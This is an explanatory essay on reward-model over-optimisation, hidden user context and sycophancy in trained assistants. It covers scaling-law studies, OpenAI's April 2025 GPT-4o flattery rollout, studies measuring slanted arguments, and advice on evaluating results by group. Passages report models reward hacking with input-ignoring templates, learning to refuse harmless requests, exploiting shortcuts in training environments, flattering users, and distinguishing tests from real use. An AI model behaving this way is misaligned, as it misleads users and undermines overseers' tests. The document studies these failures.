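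As before, A suits the 70% of askers without hypertension and B suits the other 30%. The last column uses the earlier utilities, in which A is worth 1 to the first group and B is worth 10 to the second.

| How the answer is chosen | Suitable, no hypertension | Suitable, hypertension | Suitable, average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.85 |
| Best of eight, shared score | 99.6% | 0.4% | 69.8% | 0.71 |
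| Best of eight, user's own condition | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3.69 |

A developer who tracked only the average share of suitable answers would see it rise from 50% to 69.8% and might release the change, although people with hypertension now almost never get the warning. Average utility falls by more than half, but developers can't usually observe utility. The size of the reward model's error doesn't matter here because selection uses only the order of the scores. A lead of 0.01 for A has the same effect as a lead of 10.

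In reinforcement learning the size of the gap does matter, along with the penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the earlier model. If training fully succeeds, the odds of the two answers become

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{\,(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

A 70–30 vote for A gives it a score lead of about 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, the assistant gives A 70% of the time, matching the vote. With $\beta = 0.15$, it gives A 99.6% of the time. The penalty limits how far the assistant moves from its original behaviour, but it can't correct a move in the wrong direction. In both best-of-eight rows of the table, the assistant has moved the same distance for every user ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of about 0.67), but in one row it serves everybody and in the other it fails 30% of people.

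### When a higher score means worse answers

Over-optimisation is training or selection that keeps raising a score after the quality it stands for has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised an assistant against each small model and checked the results with the gold model.

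The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$ and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but adding a drift penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve.

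Random error in the score cannot explain the fall by itself. If the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two have equal variance, half of any gain in the score is real, so the assistant still improves. Quality falls only if the errors grow or change in kind as the assistant's answers become more unusual. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons while optimisation concentrates on answers whose scores are much too high.

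Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recently worked out how much the number of comparisons limits the gain. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted drift, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

More drift stops helping once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, and beyond that the developer risks over-optimising. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and as many as 8,192 answers per prompt. The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. If the formula holds, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. They have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training an assistant.

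Neither study measures the coffee problem directly. A gold model gives each prompt and answer a single score, so the small models' only error is learning that score imperfectly. More comparisons reduce that error. When the context is hidden, however, more comparisons bring the reward model closer to the 70–30 average, which still puts A first. In the coffee table, average utility never rises and starts to fall with the second sample.

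Dropping the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train the assistant directly on comparisons follow the same kind of curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

Training on a faulty reward can also give the assistant new faults. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that handle more than one type of input, such as images and text. A more reliable check rejected a disproportionate share of the answers whose rewards had risen in training. Some models settled on a template that earned a high reward whatever the input, which is the extreme case of ignoring context. Others learned to refuse harmless or ambiguous requests.

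The problem persists at the leading companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that about half of the training environments for operating a computer through its screen either rewarded unintended shortcuts or left them open. Earlier checks missed these shortcuts partly because they used older models that were not capable enough to find them. Anthropic has removed these environments from future training until it can improve them.

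### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a released assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

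Offline tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but flattery wasn't on their list of things to check, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company released the update despite the testers' doubts because the users who tried it had liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

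OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It added tests for flattery to its release process, promised to weigh hands-on testing more heavily, and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give early feedback. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also says a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and proposes giving them more control.

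Some of this was missed context, because a thumbs-up doesn't record what the user needed. Encouragement may help someone who is nervous about a sound plan and harm someone about to quit their job in anger, and both may give a thumbs-up. OpenAI also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

But hidden context does not seem to have been the main cause. Insincere praise is a poor answer for nearly everyone, so a reward model with perfect information about each user could still have gone wrong if its target was the thumbs-up. That signal measured the wrong thing, OpenAI gave it too much weight among the other signals, and managers overruled the people who had noticed a problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The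 episode is therefore good evidence that optimising for approval can make an assistant worse while the usual measurements improve, but only weak evidence about hidden context.

### Flattery in current assistants

Flattery often involves using context where it isn't relevant. The fact that a user holds an opinion may properly affect the tone of an answer or which objections it needs to address, but it has no bearing on whether the opinion is correct.

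Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including some of the leading models of September 2026. They used 30 decisions, such as how to divide an investment or how much money to give a stranger. Each model received every decision twice, from users leaning in opposite directions. The relevant considerations were the same in both versions, so an impartial adviser should raise roughly the same ones. Averaged over the decisions, all 102 models gave more arguments for the option the user already favored. This slant has shown no significant trend since 2024.

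That seems to conflict with what the companies report. OpenAI described "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy for GPT-5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that sycophancy is markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic measures unprompted, excessive praise and the validation of bad ideas, while Conlon and Schwardmann count arguments. A model could stop praising bad plans and still give three arguments for a plan for every two against it. One company's progress between two models could also be too small to show in an average over 17 companies.

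Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make some of the same decisions with or without a chatbot. The chatbot's arguments favoured each person's initial leaning, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those without a chatbot, by about 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would move further apart. The chatbot seems to have supplied enough useful information to outweigh its slant, and people's answers to questions with a correct solution became somewhat more accurate. The slant still mattered, because a version instructed to flatter more brought people no closer together than having no chatbot.

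Correcting flattery has drawbacks too. People who tried Claude Sonnet 5 before its release found it less warm in personal conversations than its predecessor, and Anthropic found slightly more "wet blanket" replies in its tests, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. A reward that penalises all agreement will also penalise agreeing with users who are right.

### What users approve of

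In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to create one objective and two flattering versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and compared them with a baseline that had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one version, half to discuss policy questions and half to get comments on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

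People did not prefer more flattery than they already get, though. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the flattering versions no higher than the baseline, and Conlon and Schwardmann's rated extra flattery slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The two studies suggest that current assistants are close to the level of agreement users like, and that moving in either direction would lower approval. A company that trains on approval therefore has little reason to make its models more or less flattering.

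The objective version had instructions to point out problems and hold its position under pressure, so people may have disliked its manner as much as its accuracy. An assistant that disagreed more tactfully might lose less approval.

### Checking results by group and situation

For the coffee question, the most informative check is to report the average separately for people with and without hypertension, because the difference between 99.6% and 0.4% is obvious. Developers have started to report some results this way. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for users under 18, alongside an update to GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported safer responses in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, and more consistent limits for users under 18. However, these tests check safety rules and don't measure which groups get less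 useful answers.

Small groups need their own samples. If 1% of users have some condition, 1,000 random conversations will include about ten of them, too few to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 90% one. Splitting the results into many parts also creates false alarms. Conlon and Schwardmann found one decision out of 30 in which the chatbot seemed to push people apart, at a threshold where chance alone would produce one or two. A developer who finds a bad result in one group should repeat the test on new conversations before retraining.

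Some facts about users are unavailable or too sensitive to collect. Paired situations avoid this problem because the tester writes the context. For coffee, the test set would include a user who mentions hypertension, one who says they have none, and one with hypertension who is asking for a healthy friend. The warning should appear only in the first case. Counting a pair as correct only when both answers are suitable makes it obvious when an assistant ignores context. The assistant trained on the shared score would answer both of the first two users suitably only 0.4% of the time, against 99.2% for one that used the condition.

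The set also needs pairs in which the answer should stay the same. Conlon and Schwardmann's pairs with opposite leanings are one example. Naveed and Fain used another, in which two people describe the same quarrel from opposite sides, and an assistant fails if it tells both that they did nothing wrong. PairPref has a third kind of pair, in which a stored preference applies in one situation but not in the other. An assistant can pass one kind and fail another, so a developer should report the results for each kind separately.

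### Checking approval against later results

A user with hypertension may give answer A a thumbs-up at first and regret relying on it after seeing a doctor. To detect this, a developer could ask a sample of users to rate the answer again some days later, when they know how the advice turned out, and compare the two ratings for each kind of request. Immediate approval is a poor reward for the kinds of request where the later rating is much lower.

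There is less evidence for this check than for the others. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but it doesn't explain in either of its two accounts how it would measure that. Naveed and Fain collected ratings straight after use, as did Conlon and Schwardmann. Both studies also compared ratings with something else, such as the quality of an email or the accuracy of a decision. In tasks with a measurable result, that may be a better comparison than a second opinion, because people won't always connect a bad outcome with the advice that caused it. For example, someone whose blood pressure rises after months of heavy coffee drinking may still think well of the cheerful answer.

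### Reviewing disagreement

Cases where people disagree or measurements conflict are worth reading by hand. Wide score distributions and split votes can give a rough idea of which requests to read. Risk-averse scoring can't replace this reading because it would penalise the blood pressure warning.

Before the GPT-4o release, the most important disagreement was between the expert testers and the A/B test. OpenAI concluded that it should be critical of measurements that conflict with hands-on testing. Testers' judgments shouldn't always override measurements, though. After the pilot of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic noted that some of the users' complaints did not match its measurements. When the two conflict, somebody should read the conversations behind both results before the release goes ahead and write down which context each side had in mind.

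### Before release and after it

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the finished system with human judgements kept out of training, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, because a high reward score isn't enough. But human judgements collected from the same annotators with the same bare prompts would leave out the same context. In the coffee example, a thousand new comparisons would again favour A by about 70 to 30, so the faulty assistant would appear to have learned its task.

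Companies now run much broader tests before release. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic had another model run about 2,900 test sessions from about 1,450 scenarios, and a third model judged the behaviour. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the choice of scenarios, and that they are mainly useful for comparing models. It also found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. This has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far, but it is a reason to keep checking after release.

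In its report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that live measurements show how common a problem is and can detect changes in how people use the model, while its offline tests concentrate on long, difficult conversations close to the worst case. Live measurements may therefore miss a rare but severe failure, and offline tests may miss a mild one that affects millions of people. Two days of live use made the GPT-4o problem clear. OpenAI said at the time that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. Later in 2025, it published new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health and used them to compare the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model.
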